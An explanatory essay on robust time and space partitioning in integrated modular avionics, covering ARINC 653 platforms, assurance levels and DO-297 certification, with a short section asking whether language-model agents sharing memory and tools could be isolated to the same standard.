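# Robust partitioning in integrated modular avionics, and whether language-model agents can be isolated in the same way

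## Why aircraft functions share computers and what partitioning must guarantee

In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several aircraft functions, such as flight management, cockpit displays and fuel control, run on shared computers and networks. Earlier airliners gave each function its own computer. Sharing saves weight and hardware, but an error in one function's software can damage or delay another, and an aircraft maker must show the certification authorities how the design prevents this. Designers usually use robust partitioning, which gives each function a partition, a fixed share of memory, processor time and communication. The shared machine enforces these limits even when the software inside a partition is faulty. Airliners have flown with partitioned computers since the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995. The definitions, proofs and tests that engineers have developed since then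 set a demanding standard for a newer kind of sharing, in which several language-model agents use the same memory, tools and servers.

### One computer per function

In the older arrangement, called a federated architecture, each function has its own computer, linked to the others only by data lines. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, Rushby (1999) wrote that the major functions of a large transport aircraft use up to 50 processors among them. Many of these are duplicates that protect against hardware failure. Primary flight control typically has four or more copies of its computer, the autopilot has three, flight management has two, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, has one. Each computer adds to the cost of purchase, power, cooling and maintenance. The functions also cannot share spares, so one failed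 processor may keep the aircraft on the ground while dozens of others still work.

In return, separate computers contain faults without any added mechanism, because the functions share so little. A runaway program in the autothrottle's computer cannot overwrite the display computer's memory or use up its processor time, since it has no connection to either. The worst it can do to the displays is send them bad data, and engineers can design a receiving function to detect and tolerate that.

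### What sharing saves

Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) describes the Boeing 777's system as the first IMA system in air transport. It put the processing for ten functions in two cabinets of plug-in modules. The later Boeing 787 has a common core that hosts up to 80 functions and replaced more than 100 separate units, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005). Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007) reports that 22 software functions on the Airbus A380 share a set of standard modules, which Airbus says halved the number of different processor parts. Airlines therefore have fewer kinds of spares to stock.

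The weight figures all come from manufacturers, and they measure different things. Boeing (2004) expected shared computing and reduced wiring to save "thousands of pounds" on the aircraft that became the 787. Its later figure was 2,000 pounds (907 kg), but that compared the whole avionics suite, including lighter radios, with those of earlier comparable aircraft. GE claimed that the similar core on the 777X would save hundreds of pounds by sending digital signals through less wiring, according to Aviation Today's *GE Aviation to Bring Common Core System to Boeing 777X* (2014). GE's figure is narrower, so it is probably a better guide to how much weight integration alone saves. The evidence on power is thinner. A Honeywell manager said the whole purpose of IMA was to save weight and power, but the only firm figure for power is a 39 percent cut on the 777 between the first and second generations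 of its shared system. Because both generations share computers, that figure does not measure the benefit of sharing.

Rushby thought that splitting functions into smaller pieces and giving each piece its own cheap processor would differ less from sharing a computer than it appears to. The parts of a single function depend closely on one another, so the resulting distributed system would need much the same coordination services as a shared one. He also saw a safety problem in the federated design. The autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, and no higher function coordinates them, even though a change in either thrust or pitch affects the other. This produces a confusing set of control modes that pilots misread, and Rushby linked problems of this kind to fatal crashes. He proposed closer cooperation between functions, which makes isolation harder to define.

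Aircraft makers keep some functions off the shared computer. The 787's fly-by-wire computers come as a separate package and condition their own electrical power. A Honeywell director attributed this choice to "the very high criticality" of flight control. The A380's flight management software also has its own computer.

### Assurance levels and the cost of a bad neighbour

In an IMA design, the shared hardware and operating software form the platform, and each aircraft function's software runs on it as a hosted application. A faulty application could monopolise the processor or the network, corrupt another application's memory, or send commands to another's actuators. Rushby judged it almost impossible for an application to defend itself, because the defence would have to run on the same resource the faulty application was disrupting, so the platform has to provide the protection.

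How much protection is enough depends on how severe a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and limits how often each may occur. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software, software has a corresponding assurance level, designated by a letter. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78* that this level depends on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* lists the level that corresponds to each class.

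| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
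| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The probabilities apply to the failure condition, and the letter determines which objectives the software's development and checking must meet, from the most rigorous at level A to none at level E. The FAA also allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Its fail-safe design principles include isolation, so that one component's failure does not cause another's.

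On the 777, a level D maintenance program can share a processor with a level A gateway that passes signals between the aircraft's data buses. If nothing separated them, a stray write from the maintenance program could corrupt the gateway, so an error in the maintenance program could be as serious as an error in the gateway. Because the worst effect of an error determines a program's level, the maintenance program would then be level A software, and its developers would need to produce level A evidence for all of it. The same would apply to every other program on the processor, since each would have to meet the level of the most critical one. Honeywell avoided this with an operating system that partitions both memory and time, and Aviation Today reports that its suppliers could develop and verify the level A, C and D applications independently.

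The expense of raising levels would reduce the savings that justified IMA. Rushby also pointed out that if every addition to a critical function needs level A evidence, engineers will leave out software that is useful but not essential, including continuous self-tests and advisory messages to the pilot that might have improved safety. Partitioning removes that deterrent, but the partitioning mechanism must be at least as trustworthy as the most critical application it protects.

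Rushby advised partitioning even between two level A applications, though he reports that some people had suggested it was unnecessary. A buffer overflow in one application can corrupt another's data without disturbing the application that caused it, so that application may pass all its own tests. Showing that software has no unintended effects is also much harder than showing that it does its job, and the developers of each application may never have considered the pathways that sharing creates.

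### Design faults, not dead processors

Partitioning addresses the hazard that sharing a processor adds, which is that a mistake in the design or coding of one application can affect another. Rushby took this to be the proper target. Partitioning cannot help when the processor itself fails, because every application on it stops. An application with its own processor would also stop if that processor failed, and the remedy in both cases is to run copies on other hardware.

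Partitioning must stop a design fault in one flight function from spreading to others, even if the original fault is serious and the software is certified. Engineers design aircraft to survive a fault in, say, the autothrottle on the assumption that other functions still work, and a fault that spreads to the automatic landing function breaks that assumption. Certification doesn't remove the need for containment, because certification effort is proportional to the consequences of failure. A less critical application may therefore legitimately contain errors that nobody would accept in a critical one.

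Applications that share a processor need to be protected from each other, even though designers who put them there must already have decided that the aircraft can survive losing both at once. Rushby's reason was that an application with corrupted data may keep running and issue wrong commands, which is often worse than issuing none. Functions on separate processors may also share something easier to overlook, such as a data bus, through which a fault in one can affect the other, even though nobody has decided that they could safely fail together.

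EASA's *Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) defines robust partitioning more widely than Rushby does, as a means of assuring the intended isolation "in all circumstances", including hardware failures as well as design errors and anomalous behaviour. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Rushby accepted that some hardware faults are a legitimate concern of partitioning, namely those that break the boundary between partitions. For example, a flipped bit in the circuit that guards memory could send one application's writes into another's data, which could not happen to an application alone on its processor. Neither definition requires a partition to keep working after its processor fails.

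### Two Gold Standards

Sharing creates the hazard, so the natural comparison is with a system that shares nothing. Rushby's Gold Standard requires a partitioned system to contain faults as effectively as an idealised system in which each partition has its own processor and peripherals and all communication between partitions travels on dedicated lines. EASA sets essentially the same aim, asking for isolation and independence equivalent to those of a federated system.

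This is a good benchmark for platform designers but less useful to application developers, because the idealised system does not exist and so cannot be tested. Rushby therefore offered another formulation, the Alternative Gold Standard, which he credited to engineers at the avionics manufacturer Collins. It requires that software in other partitions have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in a given partition.

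A little notation brings out what that promises. Write *B*(*x*, *n*) for everything an application does, including when it does it, where *x* stands for its own inputs and *n* for whatever software occupies the other partitions. The Alternative Gold Standard then says that

*B*(*x*, *n*) = *B*(*x*, *n*′)

for every *x* and every pair *n* and *n*′, including faulty programs. An empty partition is simply one of the possible values of *n*. A supplier can therefore test an application on the real platform with the other partitions empty, and the results will still hold once other companies' software has moved in. For an aircraft like the A380, on which some eleven suppliers provide hosted software, this is a large practical gain. It also allows certification credit to accumulate piece by piece, which is the basis of DO-297, the industry's guidance for certifying IMA systems.

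Results from tests with empty neighbours carry over to other neighbours because the equation holds, but passing those tests is no evidence that it does. The equation covers every possible neighbour, including those nobody has written yet, and that claim needs other support.

The equation is too strict for a working aircraft, though, because flight functions exchange data all the time. If a navigation application sends altitude to the displays, replacing it with an empty partition should change what the displays show. Even in the test with empty partitions, engineers usually have to install stubs, small programs that supply the expected data. Rushby acknowledged that "unaffected" must be qualified to allow intended effects and exclude unintended ones, but in 1999 he left that work undone. *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1999) addresses the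 same difficulty with a formal model that allows controlled communication without unintended interference.

One way to write the amendment is to separate the permitted messages from everything else about the neighbours. Let *m* be the data that reach an application through its authorised channels, along with the times at which they arrive. The requirement becomes

*B*(*x*, *m*, *n*) = *B*(*x*, *m*, *n*′).

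If the messages a partition receives are held fixed, nothing else about the other partitions may affect it. A list of which applications may influence which others is too coarse to express this requirement. Rushby observed that ordinary noninterference, a security property under which one party's actions make no difference to what another can observe, fails here for that reason. Once such a rule allows *A* to influence *B*, it no longer distinguishes a proper message from *A* overwriting *B*'s private data.

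Even with the amendment, partitioning cannot stop a faulty neighbour from sending a bad *m*. Rushby (2001) states in *Modular Certification* that, under partitioning, a faulty component can affect a healthy one only by supplying faulty data or by doing its own job wrongly. The receiver must therefore protect itself against these faults. In his example, a thrust reverser uses sensor data from the engine controller. Its designers give it a way to check that the data are sound and recent, and a safe course of action if the data stop or become corrupt. Containment in an aircraft thus depends on both a platform that blocks every unauthorised path and applications that can cope with bad input on the authorised ones.

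### Space and time

Comparing a shared machine with a federated one exposes two kinds of unauthorised path, and Rushby defined a form of partitioning against each.

Space partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, whether in memory or in transit, and from commanding that partition's private devices or actuators. A maintenance program would violate it by overwriting another application's stored altitude or sending a command to that application's valve.

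Time partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another receives from shared resources. This service includes the resource's speed, how often and for how long an application can use it, and the latency (delay) and jitter (variation in delay) of that access. An application stuck in an endless loop would violate time partitioning if it kept the processor past the end of its turn. An application that never overran its turn would also violate it if it slowed a shared bus enough to make another partition's output late. For flight control, a correct answer that comes too late may be as bad as a wrong one. Partitioning is robust when both properties hold even if a hosted application is faulty. The usual basis for robust partitioning is ARINC 653, the industry standard for partitioned avionics operating systems.

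The definition of space partitioning rules out changing a neighbour's data but does not cover reading it. Rushby gave the example of two applications that take turns using the same scratch memory. Each starts afresh on its turn, and its developers have verified that it works whatever the memory contains at that point. The arrangement is safe because leftover data cannot alter what a healthy application does, but it does not keep data secret, because the next application could read what the last one left behind. Avionics partitioning protects applications from faulty neighbours and relies on healthy ones not to read each other's data.

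### The same question for agents

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading text, calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is a program or service that the model can call, such as a web search or a mail account. The context window is all the text that the model can use to produce its next output. A memory store is a file or database that agents write to, and text from it is later loaded into a context window. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that assembles the context, runs the tool calls and stores the memory.

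Several agents may share a context window, a memory store, a set of tools or the server that runs the model. The Gold Standard would require that a fault in one agent spread no further than if each had its own copy of everything and fixed lines for messages. The Alternative Gold Standard, amended to allow for those messages, would require each agent to act in the same way and at the same speed whatever the others were doing, so that a test of one agent alone would remain valid when it ran alongside others. Can agents that share these resources meet either standard, and what evidence would be enough to show it?

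## How an ARINC 653 platform divides memory, time and communication

On an aircraft computer, the separation between partitions depends on processor hardware, a small amount of privileged software and tables that engineers fix before flight. Part 1 of ARINC 653, published in 1997, defines the services applications use to manage their processes, keep time, exchange messages and handle errors. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026) points out that Part 1 leaves the implementation to the supplier. Two platforms can therefore run the same application but protect it by different means.

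The privileged software is the kernel, which divides the machine among the partitions. A second layer of operating software schedules the work inside each partition. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations* (Krodel, 2004), a study for the FAA, notes that some suppliers put both layers in the kernel. This makes the operating system easier to build but slows every call an application makes to its scheduler.

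### Tables fixed before flight

The system integrator, the company that combines the platform with its applications, writes the configuration tables. For each partition, the tables list the memory it owns, when and for how long it runs, which ports and devices it may use, and how the platform should respond to each kind of error. The kernel keeps these tables where no partition can write to them.

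In an invented example, a computer runs three applications. Air Data calculates altitude, Display shows it to the pilots, and Maintenance logs equipment faults. The kernel occupies the first 16 megabytes (MB) of memory, and the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds (ms).

| Partition | Windows in each 100 ms | Memory | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Data | 0–20 ms and 50–70 ms | 16–20 MB | Sends altitude |
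| Display | 20–50 ms | 20–36 MB | Receives altitude |
| Maintenance | 70–100 ms | 36–44 MB | None |

Because the allocation is fixed, an engineer can check before flight that no windows or memory regions overlap, and no application can use up memory that another will need later. The platform may hold more than one schedule, for example for different phases of flight. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) explains that only one schedule is active at a time and that engineers must design and verify each one in advance.

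### How the hardware blocks a stray write

The processor has at least two modes. Applications run in user mode and the kernel in supervisor mode. Code in user mode cannot change the mode, set the clock or alter the memory tables. If it tries, the processor switches to supervisor mode and passes control to the kernel, an event called a trap. However, Rushby cited reports of commercial chips on which user-mode instructions could still halt or hang the machine.

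The memory management unit (MMU), a circuit between the processor and its memory, checks every address an application uses. Its tables translate each address into a physical location and record whether the application may read, write or execute what is there. While Maintenance runs, it can use only the table entries that lead to its own 8 MB. If it tries to write to any other address, the MMU blocks the write and causes a trap.

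Most devices appear to the processor as memory locations, so the same tables determine which partition can command which device. Rushby gives the example of the Clementine spacecraft, which had no such check and was lost after a software fault sent garbage over a bus and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

All of this protection depends on correct tables. Krodel advises that the tables should not change after the applications start, and that a separate tool should check them for overlapping regions. The software that generates them needs assurance evidence too. Krodel also reports that some of the registers controlling memory access on the PowerPC processors in the study had no parity check, so radiation could flip a bit in one without the processor detecting it.

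All the processes in an ARINC 653 partition share the same memory, so they are more like threads than processes on a desktop computer. The MMU does not separate them, so a faulty process in Display can corrupt the rest of Display.

### The repeating major frame

The kernel runs the partitions in a fixed, repeating sequence called the major frame. A timer interrupt ends each time window. The kernel then saves the processor's registers, loads the next partition's registers and memory tables, and sets the timer for the next switch. Applications cannot adjust the clock, because one that could might give itself more time.

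A partition may have several windows in a frame. Air Data has two because it must update the altitude every 50 ms. If it finishes early, the processor stays idle for the rest of the window, even if another partition has work waiting. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) describes this behaviour in the ARINC 653 scheduler of Xen, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine.

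Leaving this time unused keeps each partition's timing independent of the others. If Display could start as soon as Air Data finished, its timing would depend on how long Air Data took, and a test of Display alone would no longer predict its timing in service. Krodel describes a proposal to fill idle time with low-priority background work from any partition. But if a process in the scheduled partition wakes up during that work, the time needed to switch back to it comes out of that partition's window.

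Within its window, a partition schedules its own processes by priority, and an urgent process can interrupt a less urgent one. Some processes run periodically, and others wait for an event such as a message. Applications create all their processes during start-up, and trying to create one later is an error. Scheduling mistakes are still possible within a partition. In a priority inversion, for example, an urgent process waits for a resource that a less urgent one holds, while medium-priority processes keep the holder from running. Rushby attributed the communication breakdowns between the Mars Pathfinder lander and its rover in 1997 to this fault. On a partitioned computer, a priority inversion could make an application miss its own deadlines but could not take time from another partition's window.

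### Sampling and queuing ports

Partitions exchange data through ports, and the configuration tables determine which ports are connected. A new message in a sampling port replaces the old one, so the reader always gets the latest value. A queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver reads them. Altitude suits a sampling port, while fault reports suit a queuing port because each report matters.

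*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) represents the permitted connections as a matrix with an entry for each ordered pair of partitions. In the example, only the entry from Air Data to Display would allow any flow, so Display cannot send anything back, and Maintenance cannot exchange data with either of them.

The kernel usually copies each message from the sender's memory to the receiver's, sometimes through its own buffer. To avoid copying large messages, some systems change the memory tables so that the receiver can read the sender's buffer. Krodel urges careful scrutiny of this method because it changes memory access while the system is running.

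Suppose Air Data writes the altitude 15 ms into each of its windows. Display starts at 20 ms and reads a value that is 5 ms old. Air Data writes again at 65 ms, but Display does not run until 120 ms, when the value written at 115 ms has already replaced the one from 65 ms. Display misses half the messages, which does no harm because it needs only the latest altitude.

If Air Data stopped, the last altitude would remain in the port. ARINC 653 therefore lets the integrator set a refresh period for a sampling port, and the platform marks any message older than that as invalid when the receiver reads it. Rushby favoured a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the sender specifies how long a value will remain accurate, since the sender has better information about this than the receiver. If an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1 percent of its range per second,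 and the receiver needs it to within 0.5 percent, a perfectly accurate reading stays within that tolerance for 500 ms.

Rushby also argued that, with fixed windows, no partition should stop and wait for another to reply. A faulty partition might never reply, and even a healthy one could not reply until its next window. The sender should instead send its request, continue with other work, and check for a reply when it next runs.

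### A fault in one application

The operating system's health monitor detects, reports and responds to errors. The configuration tables assign each kind of error to the process, partition or module level. At process level, the application's own error handler deals with the error, perhaps by restarting the process. At partition level, the kernel can restart the whole application, and at module level it can reset the computer. The integrator can also configure the system to ignore an error or run a special recovery routine. When an application causes an error, the time spent handling it comes out of that application's window.

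Suppose a process in Maintenance starts searching its log at 70 ms and must finish by 130 ms. The log's end marker is missing, so the search wraps round to the beginning and never ends.

At 100 ms the timer interrupts the loop. The kernel saves Maintenance's registers and loads Air Data's, and Air Data begins the next frame on time. The search misses its deadline at 130 ms, while Maintenance is not running. The kernel stores clock events for a partition until its next window, so the health monitor reports the missed deadline when Maintenance resumes at 170 ms. The tables assign this error to process level, so Maintenance's error handler runs and restarts the search.

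This time the search begins with a corrupted pointer and, at 172 ms, tries to write to an address outside Maintenance's memory. The MMU finds no usable entry for that address, blocks the write and causes a trap, so no other partition's data change. The tables classify memory violations as partition-level errors, and the kernel restarts Maintenance. The restart uses the remaining 28 ms of the window and, if necessary, Maintenance's later windows. Air Data and Display keep running on schedule.

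If the fault keeps returning, the platform can switch to another prepared schedule in which a simpler program replaces the faulty one. The integrator would reserve a module-level reset for errors such as a fault in the kernel, because it stops all three applications.

If the corrupted pointer held an address inside Maintenance's own 8 MB, the MMU would allow the write, and Maintenance might keep running with a damaged log.

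### Leaks on a single core

According to Dobbing's *Building Partitioned Architectures Based on the Ravenscar Profile*, only interrupts activate the kernel once the first partition is running. They come from the timer at the end of a window, from a fault, or from a device that has finished a transfer. In the example, the timer and fault interrupts protected Air Data. Device activity is harder to control, because it can continue after the partition that started it has stopped.

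Some devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor. On some machines these transfers also bypass the MMU. If Maintenance gave a disk controller the wrong address, the controller could overwrite Air Data's memory. Rushby suggested limiting the addresses the device can produce, if necessary by cutting or hard-wiring some of its address lines. Another option is to put the device on a private bus, with a separate memory that both the device and the processor can access.

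A DMA transfer to the correct address can still violate time partitioning. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, describes a transfer that continues past the end of one window and competes for memory with the next partition. The kernel must prevent this. One method Rushby proposed is to make a device's registers unavailable for the last few milliseconds of a window, so that the application cannot start a transfer too late to finish. *System considerations for robust time and space partitioning in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan, 2008) demonstrates timing problems of this general kind, and ways to overcome them, on a sample system running the commercial operating system VxWorks 653.

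Device interrupts take processor time even when the kernel postpones most of the work of handling them. If a device belonging to Maintenance interrupts at 10 ms, the kernel must spend part of Air Data's window recording the event. The integrator could allow for some number of interrupts in every window, but a faulty device might produce far more. A safer method is to block the interrupt until Maintenance runs. Alternatively, the application can poll the device (check it regularly for new data), which Krodel reports that ARINC 653 recommends. Both methods slow the response, because an event that arrives just after Maintenance's window closes must wait 70 ms for the next window.

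Partitions can also affect each other, less obviously, through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used code and data. Each partition starts with the cache as the previous one left it. In Krodel's example, four partitions each run for 25 ms in a 100 ms frame. The first three use little of the cache, so most of the fourth's data is still there when it runs, and it passes its timing tests. Then the third changes its mode of operation and reads a large amount of data, which displaces the fourth's. The fourth must now fetch its data from slower main memory and may miss its deadline, even though every partition has stayed within its own memory and time windows.

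Switching the cache off would remove the problem but slow every application. The integrator could instead allow enough time in each window to reload the entire cache, though this takes up a larger share of short windows. An allowance of 2 ms, for instance, would take a tenth of each Air Data window.

The kernel can also empty the cache at every switch, so that the next partition always starts with an empty one. If the cache holds changes that have not yet reached main memory, the kernel must first write them back. The time this takes depends on what the previous partition did, so the integrator has to allow for the worst case. If the cache sends every change to main memory immediately, the kernel only has to mark the cache's contents as invalid, which is very fast.

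The MMU has a similar cache for address translations. On some processors, the operating system loads a translation only when an application first needs it, so a memory access can take much longer than usual. In *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*, Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023) removed this delay with fully static memory mapping. Their tools calculate every translation at build time. The kernel loads all of a partition's translations at the start of its window and leaves them unchanged until the window ends.

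On an avionics computer with a 1.2 GHz PowerPC processor, loading 64 translations took at most 3.52 microseconds, less than 0.02 percent of a 20 ms window. The method cut the worst-case time for a memory access by more than 650 nanoseconds. Its main constraint is that all of a partition's translations must fit in the MMU at once. The smallest processor that Cheptsov and Khoroshilov considered has room for 16 translations, and the basic code and data regions of the kernel and one application use four. Other processors fill the translation cache automatically, so the kernel can prepare it only by reading from each block of memory in advance.

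Static mapping also makes the protection easier to check. One tool compares the finished memory layout with the requirements before the software runs. Another tries permitted and forbidden accesses on the real computer. If a permitted access fails or a forbidden one succeeds, the layout, the kernel or the hardware may contain an error.

The end of a window is another weak point. The kernel sometimes blocks interrupts briefly while it updates its own records, and a timer interrupt that arrives then has to wait. An application error just before the switch can cause a similar delay, because the kernel may start handling the error in one window and finish in the next. Krodel and Romanski recommend that the kernel postpone handling the error until the partition that caused it runs again. If the kernel cannot do this, the integrator must include the longest possible delay in the timing margins.

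A partition may also run out of time while it is using a shared device. The kernel can take the device away, but the device may be in an unusable state. Rushby proposes giving the device to a separate management partition, which handles requests from the other applications. It accepts only a limited number from each, so a faulty application cannot crowd out the rest.

Rapita Systems considers partitioning on a single core difficult but largely solved. It considers partitioning on multicore processors much harder, because partitions that run at the same time can slow each other down by competing for memory.

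### Limits on the network

Applications on different computers share a network, where a faulty sender could crowd out other senders' messages. Rushby argued that the only certain protection is a separate component that controls each sender's access and does not fail when the sender does. ARINC 664 Part 7, the standard for the Ethernet networks on airliners such as the Airbus A380, places this control in the network switches. Each stream of messages follows a virtual link, a one-way path from one sender to a fixed set of receivers. For each link, the integrator sets a maximum size for frames (single network packets) and a minimum time between the starts of consecutive frames.

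Suppose that Air Data also sends its altitude to another computer every 50 ms, in frames of up to 200 bytes. The standard offers gaps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 ms. The integrator chooses 32 ms, the longest gap that does not delay the messages. The most that this link can carry is

200 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 0.032 seconds = 50,000 bits per second,

or 0.05 percent of a network that runs at 100 million bits per second. If Air Data began sending continuously, its computer would still release only one frame every 32 ms. If the computer's network hardware failed to enforce the gap, the first switch would discard the excess. Because every link has such a limit, engineers can calculate the longest time that a frame might wait behind others.

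### What compliance leaves open

An operating system can provide all the ARINC 653 services and still let partitions interfere with each other through a cache or a DMA transfer. The 2019 edition of Part 1 says that it does not give the complete hardware and software requirements for partitioning or explain how to implement it properly. It also says, as quoted by Rapita Systems: "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning."

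## The certification argument under DO-297

Compliance with ARINC 653 does not establish robust partitioning, so an aircraft maker has to argue for it separately. The usual framework is DO-297, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2005. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published an equivalent text, ED-124, in 2007. The FAA accepts DO-297 with additions in AC 20-170, *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, does the same in AMC 20-170. Neither guidance document is mandatory, and an applicant may propose another method.

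Nobody can test an application beside every possible neighbour, so the argument has three parts. The platform supplier shows that the platform's guarantees hold as long as its users respect certain conditions. Each application supplier shows that the application meets its requirements if those guarantees hold. The integrator then shows that the combination on this particular aircraft respects the conditions. If *U* stands for the conditions, *G* for the platform's guarantees and *R*ᵢ for the requirements of application *i*, the suppliers establish

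*U* ⇒ *G*, and *G* ⇒ *R*ᵢ for every *i*,

and the integrator establishes *U*. It follows that every application meets its requirements, even though nobody has repeated all its tests on the complete system.

### Who has to show what

*Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* (Krodel and Romanski, 2008), a research report for the FAA, describes the roles in DO-297. These include the platform supplier, the application suppliers, the system integrator and the certification applicant. The applicant, for example the aircraft manufacturer, presents the evidence and is responsible for all of it. The certification authority decides whether to approve the result, and a maintenance organisation later keeps the aircraft in its approved state. One company may take several of these roles.

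The conditions *U* are the platform's usage domain. EASA defines this as an exhaustive list of conditions, such as configuration settings and usage rules, that users must respect for the platform to keep its documented characteristics. It might include the maximum number of partitions, the shortest permitted window and the cache settings. If an integrator goes outside the usage domain, the supplier's evidence no longer supports the guarantees, even if the platform still seems to work.

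DO-297 divides the work into six tasks.

| Task | Subject | Main work specific to shared computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platform or module | Develop the shared services and protections, and document them for users |
| 2 | Application | State the application's resource needs and show that it respects the usage domain |
| 3 | Complete IMA system | Show that all the applications together respect the usage domain and that each has the resources it asked for |
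| 4 | Installation on the aircraft | Little that differs from a federated system |
| 5 | Changes | Find out what a change affects and repeat the affected work |
| 6 | Reuse | Show that earlier evidence applies to the new use |

The FAA requires Tasks 1 to 4 for a new installation and will not accept a system until it has accepted the system's modules and applications. EASA lets applicants divide the work differently if they still meet all the objectives.

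This division makes incremental acceptance possible. The authority gives credit for a platform or an application before the complete system exists, and the applicant does not have to earn that credit again when the parts are integrated. Under the 2013 circular, the FAA can record the credit in an acceptance letter. An accompanying data sheet lists the developer's assumptions, the limits on use and the work left for the integrator. The letter covers one exact version of a component, and any change invalidates it. Moving accepted software to a newer processor can also require the evidence to be reviewed again, because the FAA does not automatically treat two processors from the same family as the same hardware.

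EASA does not issue such letters. An applicant may reuse evidence from an earlier aircraft but takes full responsibility for it, and can claim formal credit only for a component that has its own equipment authorisation. The FAA has drafted AC 20-170A for public comment to replace its 2013 circular, and the draft closely follows EASA's approach.

### Looking for paths between partitions

The platform supplier's part of the argument depends on a partitioning analysis. Engineers list every resource that applications share, ask how one application could affect another through it, name the protection that prevents this, and verify that the protection works. Krodel and Romanski recommend a detailed vulnerability assessment of this kind, covering every type of memory (including queues and registers on the processor chip), scheduling, communication, interrupts and the effects of hardware failures.

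For the invented computer that runs Air Data, Display and Maintenance, part of the analysis might look like this.

| Shared resource | Possible interference | Protection | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Maintenance overwrites the altitude | Memory management unit | Check the tables for overlaps and attempt forbidden writes |
| Processor time | Maintenance never stops running | Timer interrupt | Run an endless loop and measure when the next window starts |
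| Cache | Maintenance displaces Air Data's data | Kernel empties the cache at every switch | Time Air Data after a program that fills the cache |
| Disk controller | A transfer continues into the next window | Kernel blocks transfers near the end of a window | Request the longest transfer at the last permitted moment |
| Message ports | Maintenance sends Display a false altitude | Fixed connections between ports | Try to send from every unauthorised partition |
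| Memory-protection registers | Radiation flips a bit and opens a region to the wrong partition | Regular comparison with a stored copy | Change a bit and check that the kernel detects it |
| Health monitor | An error in Maintenance restarts the whole computer | Tables assign the error to partition level | Cause each kind of error and record what restarts |

If the health monitor's tables assigned Maintenance's memory violations to module level, a bad pointer in Maintenance could stop all three applications without touching their memory. This risk is easy to overlook because the monitor's purpose is to contain faults.

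Sometimes the kernel cannot enforce a protection. If it could not block late disk transfers, for instance, the platform supplier would have to forbid them in the usage domain, and every application supplier would have to show that its software obeyed the rule. This is weaker than kernel enforcement because a faulty application might break the rule. The more an analysis relies on such rules, the less it supports a claim of *robust* partitioning.

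Krodel and Romanski also advise engineers to trace each shared resource to every application that depends on it. The results contribute to a common cause analysis, which looks for single faults that could disable several functions at once. For example, if an application has a second copy on another computer with the same kernel, one error in the kernel's design could stop both copies.

### Assurance for the kernel and its tables

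An error in the kernel could let Maintenance overwrite the altitude, so a kernel that protects a level A application must also be level A. Krodel and Romanski apply the same principle to all shared hardware and software on the platform.

The kernel may need a higher level than any of its applications. For example, two functions might each be level C because losing either one would be a major failure. If losing both together would be hazardous, the kernel they share needs level B.

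A supplier that designs a platform before its customers have chosen their applications has to assume an assurance level. If it assumes level B, adding a level A application later requires more evidence for the platform.

A correct kernel gives no protection if its tables are wrong. Maintenance's memory runs from 36 to 44 MB. If an engineer typed 16 instead of 36, the kernel would give Maintenance access to all the memory of Air Data and Display, and writing there would not cause a trap. EASA therefore assigns configuration data the same level as the software that uses them. In this example, the tables are used by a level A kernel, so they are all level A, including the entries for a level D application such as Maintenance.

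A tool that generates the tables could introduce errors. For level A software, EASA requires such a tool to meet the strictest of five qualification levels, unless another step would catch its errors. A tool that only checks the tables can miss an error but cannot create one, so it needs only level 4 or 5, the two least demanding. A supplier can save work by generating the tables with an unqualified tool and checking them with a qualified one.

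The correct software and tables also have to reach the aircraft. Mechanics can load new software without removing the computer, and an airline's spare units may include older versions, so some possible combinations are not approved. The FAA strongly recommends an automatic check that detects an invalid combination and keeps the aircraft on the ground until someone corrects it. The assurance level of the components that perform this check must reflect the danger of flying with an unapproved configuration.

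### Adding a fourth application

Suppose the authority has approved the computer with its three applications, and the aircraft maker now wants to add a fourth, Fuel, which will calculate the remaining fuel and send the total to another computer. The schedule has no free time, so the integrator takes 10 ms from Maintenance.

| Partition | Level | Windows before | Windows after | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
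| Air Data | A | 0–20 ms and 50–70 ms | Unchanged | 16–20 MB |
| Display | A | 20–50 ms | Unchanged | 20–36 MB |
| Maintenance | D | 70–100 ms | 70–90 ms | 36–44 MB |
| Fuel | C | None | 90–100 ms | 44–48 MB |

The work begins with a change impact analysis, which covers changes to the platform, the applications and the resource allocation. Here the platform and the three existing applications stay the same, but the allocation changes. Krodel and Romanski divide integration into five stages, and the change affects each one differently.

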